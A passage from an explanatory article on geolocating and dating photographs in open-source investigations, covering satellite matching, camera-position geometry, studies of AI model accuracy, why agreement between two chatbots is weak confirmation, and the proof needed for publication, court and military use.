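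The investigator should ask the model for candidate answers without suggesting one, because the model may repeat the suggestion. Zhang and Wang warned models that the user's suggested location might be wrong and told them to rely on the picture. The models followed these instructions, but their answers improved only when the picture contained readable clues.

### Matching the place and the camera

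For most photographs and videos, the most reliable check is a match with satellite images, according to Global Voices' *Herein Lie the Secrets of Geolocation* (2015). A match is more convincing when more features agree and when those features are independent of each other.

Suppose that a town has 4,000 streets and that a certain type of balcony appears on one street in 20, which leaves 200 streets. If a sharp bend and a row of pylons are each just as common, and the three features are unrelated, about 0.5 streets would have all three by chance. That is still too many to be confident in a match, but a fourth unrelated feature reduces the number to 0.025. If the investigator instead matches the balconies, shutters and roof tiles that one builder put on all his houses, these count as a single feature and there are still 200 streets to choose from.

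None of the clues Perplexity listed identifies a street. To find the street, an investigator would have to compare details such as window spacing and rooflines with street-level images of Valencia from before the flood. The upper floors would be the best place to start, because water and mud hide kerbs and road markings. The search should also extend beyond the city, since much of the worst flooding was in towns to its south, such as Paiporta. "Valencia" correctly answered the Tow Center's question, but a rescue team would need a more precise location.

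A model can suggest streets to examine, but its judgment that two pictures show the same street is weak evidence. Zhang and Wang began their study after one of them photographed a building while travelling and asked a model what it was. The model named a more famous building a few hundred metres away. The best way to catch this error is to look for features that should be in the photograph but are missing. If the famous building has a tower and the photograph shows only sky in its place, the buildings are different even if a dozen windows match, unless someone built or demolished the tower between the dates of the two pictures.

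The match can take a long time. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* describes a 19-month search for the place shown in a video dated 16 July 2014, the day before a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. The investigators were looking for a water tower they couldn't recognise in most satellite images, which show such structures from above. A black-and-white image from 2012 that had seemed useless showed the tower's long shadow, which revealed its shape. They also searched television channels' archives and found footage from 5 July showing the same tower and similar lines of trees.

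Once the investigator has the street, objects that line up in the picture give the camera position. If a lamp post hides the left edge of a doorway, the camera was somewhere on the straight line through the two. Another pair of objects gives another line, and the camera stood where the lines cross. If the lines cross at an angle θ and one of them is off by a distance e to the side, the crossing point moves by

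e / sin θ

An error of 1 m becomes 1.2 m when the lines cross at 60°, which is close to the widest angle in an ordinary phone picture, but nearly 6 m when they cross at 10°. It is therefore best to use one pair near the left edge of the photograph and one near the right. A model may give coordinates to six decimal places without having used any such lines. To test them, an analyst can plot them on a map and check whether the lamp post would hide the doorway from that point.

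Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, explains in an article carried by GIJN that investigators usually publish the match by placing the photograph beside a satellite image, with coloured boxes around the features that correspond. Bellingcat used this format to present its geolocation of the "Caesar" photographs, which a defector smuggled out of Syria. A reader who doubts the result can check each box without trusting Bellingcat or knowing how it came up with the location.

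### Dating the Valencia photograph

The flood began on 29 October 2024, so a photograph of its aftermath can't be earlier. Water in the street and uncleared cars suggest the first few days. None of the listed clues shows whether the photograph was taken on 30 or 31 October, and a shadow would help more with the hour than with the day, because the sun's path hardly changes from one day to the next. Perplexity must therefore have got the exact date from something it read online. It also found the photographer's name online, through repeated searches for people who had covered the flood. To confirm the date and the name, an investigator would ask the Associated Press for the original file and the frames taken just before and after it.

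Where there is no such record, satellite images can narrow the date. Benjamin Strick, who has worked with BBC Africa Eye and Bellingcat, looks for buildings that appear or vanish between images and then uses shadows, according to GIJN. If a house is missing from a satellite image taken in March but present in one taken in June, a photograph showing the house was taken after the March image, and a photograph showing an empty plot there was taken before the June image. Satellite data supported the date of the graves at Minab in a similar way.

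Software can also check a photograph's claimed date against the sun's position. Zhang and Wang cite a 2018 system that worked out this position from a single shadow and compared it with where the sun would have been at the claimed time and place. It flagged 91.5% of falsified photographs, but an investigator would also need to know how often it flagged genuine ones. A general model can do the arithmetic, but someone should check its measurements by hand.

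### Dividing the work

A model offers breadth and speed, and an investigator adds a match that someone else can repeat. Most published evidence for combining the two is still testimony. Postma told Columbia Journalism Review that he uses a model as "a very specific tool" for interpreting details. Mike Caulfield warned in the same article that people without some expertise can't tell when a model is doing well and when it is making things up. The Valencia picture illustrates his point. It was the only one of the ten that Perplexity got right, but Perplexity's explanations for the other nine may have looked just as sensible.

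The closest thing to a measurement comes from PhotoMappers, a US project whose volunteers have located disaster photographs for emergency managers since 2017. The volunteers use roads, signs, businesses and terrain, and a separate team reviews their answers. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, they located 457 images in three days. In *A Decade of PhotoMappers*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a system could do the same job by comparing each photograph with street-level and satellite images and ranking the possible places.

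| Where the true match appeared | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| First | 40.9% |
| In the first five | 61.1% |
| In the first ten | 69.5% |

If a volunteer went down each list of ten and never made a mistake, the success rate would rise from 41% to 69%. That is an upper limit, since real volunteers would sometimes choose wrongly. Error-free checking would take at most 5.3 checks per photograph on average. Well over half of those checks would go to photographs whose true location isn't on the list, so a volunteer needs to be good at rejecting all ten.

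Performance also varied by year, with the true match ranked first for between 25% and 65% of photographs. The system used Sinkhorn re-ranking, which usually considers all the photographs together and discourages several of them from being matched to the same place. Someone with a single photograph would not have that advantage.

Li and colleagues also compared the geographic reasoning of two vision-language models with human judgements on 30 indicators. Qwen3.6-27B matched them 67% of the time and InternVL3-8B 51%. If the indicators were yes-or-no questions, 51% would be close to chance. Both models did worse on evidence specific to one place than on the general layout of a scene. This supports the paper's recommendation that software produce candidates and people decide the ambiguous or consequential cases.

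No published trial seems to have timed investigators with and without a model as they worked out where the same photographs were taken. Postma and Ramalho found the best models faster than a person under specific conditions, but they didn't test the two together. Anthropic reports that on a different task, linking the social media accounts of invented people, Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess some 37,000 words, which an analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. A model could save much less time on a photograph, because a person takes in a picture at a glance and spends most of the time matching it to a place.

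In the COVE experiment, students judged far more captions correctly after seeing the context that the software had predicted. This is the closest result to a measured gain in geolocation accuracy, but the students did not have to locate the photographs on a map.

### Why a second model is weak confirmation

How strongly a second chatbot's agreement supports an answer depends on how the models make their mistakes. Suppose two models each name the right town for half of all photographs. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong towns, both are right 25% of the time and both give the same wrong town 2.5% of the time. When they agree, they are right in 91% of cases.

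Now suppose the same things mislead both models. Each is still right half the time, but both are right on 45% of the photographs and both give the same wrong town on 35%. When they agree, they are right only 56% of the time, barely better than one model alone.

The second example is invented too, but real models do share errors. They learn from many of the same web pages, may find the same false post when they search, and focus on the same striking object. The Ferris wheel in Bellingcat's Noordwijk photograph led models from several companies to the same wrong resort, so a majority vote would have rejected the one right answer. Showing the second model the first model's answer makes a shared error more likely, because that answer acts as a hint.

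Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. If Perplexity's answer is Valencia and Grok's is Venice, at least one is wrong, and comparing their explanations shows that the shirt is the detail to check.

Evidence confirms an answer only if it could have contradicted it. *Building expertise through UGC verification*, a guide to checking material the public posts online, gives an example from the MH17 investigation. On accounts and websites belonging to different people, Bellingcat found several videos of a convoy moving through Russia towards the Ukrainian border with the same missile launcher that people had filmed inside Ukraine on 17 July. Several people with separate cameras are unlikely to make the same mistake about where the launcher was, but two models given the same photograph can easily make the same mistake about its location.

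### How much proof each use needs

| Use | Precision | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Private lead | A city, or a short list of places | None yet, beyond a note of the model, the question and the answer |
| Published claim | As exact as the claim, often the street and the day | A match that readers can repeat, the first copy found online, and a second person's check |
| Legal evidence | A place and date exact enough for the charge | An unaltered file, a record of everyone who handled it, the full method, and a witness who can explain it |
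| Military action | The exact building or position at the present moment | Current evidence from several independent sources |

A wrong lead that is kept private usually wastes only time, so a model's answer is good enough to start with. A correct answer can still hurt someone, because a stalker can act on it without proof. Anthropic argues that much of what protects people from being found is the cost of an analyst's time, which models reduce.

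Legal use adds requirements that have little to do with accuracy. OHCHR accepts a screenshot for internal work but asks for a more thorough capture of anything that may become evidence. The report should identify gaps and uncertainties that could affect the findings, and describe the method well enough for others to repeat it. The head of an investigation may have to testify about the team's tools and decisions. Nobody can cross-examine a model, and an investigator can't explain how it arrived at a set of coordinates. The company may also have withdrawn that version by the trial. The case therefore has to rest on the match between the photograph and a satellite image, which the witness can demonstrate in court. The record should still describe the model's role, including its version, the prompt and any answers that gave a different location.

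Military action requires the most precise locations in the least time. Anthropic explains that in intelligence work, to "fix" a target means to locate it in place and time precisely enough to act. Even the company's best model was usually more than 1 km off, and Anthropic says its tests do not closely reproduce the task of finding an exact position on a thinly populated battlefield in near real time. Even a perfect location shows only where the camera was when someone took the photograph. The people in the picture may have left, and others may have moved in. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and a model's estimate from an old photograph can't meet that requirement.
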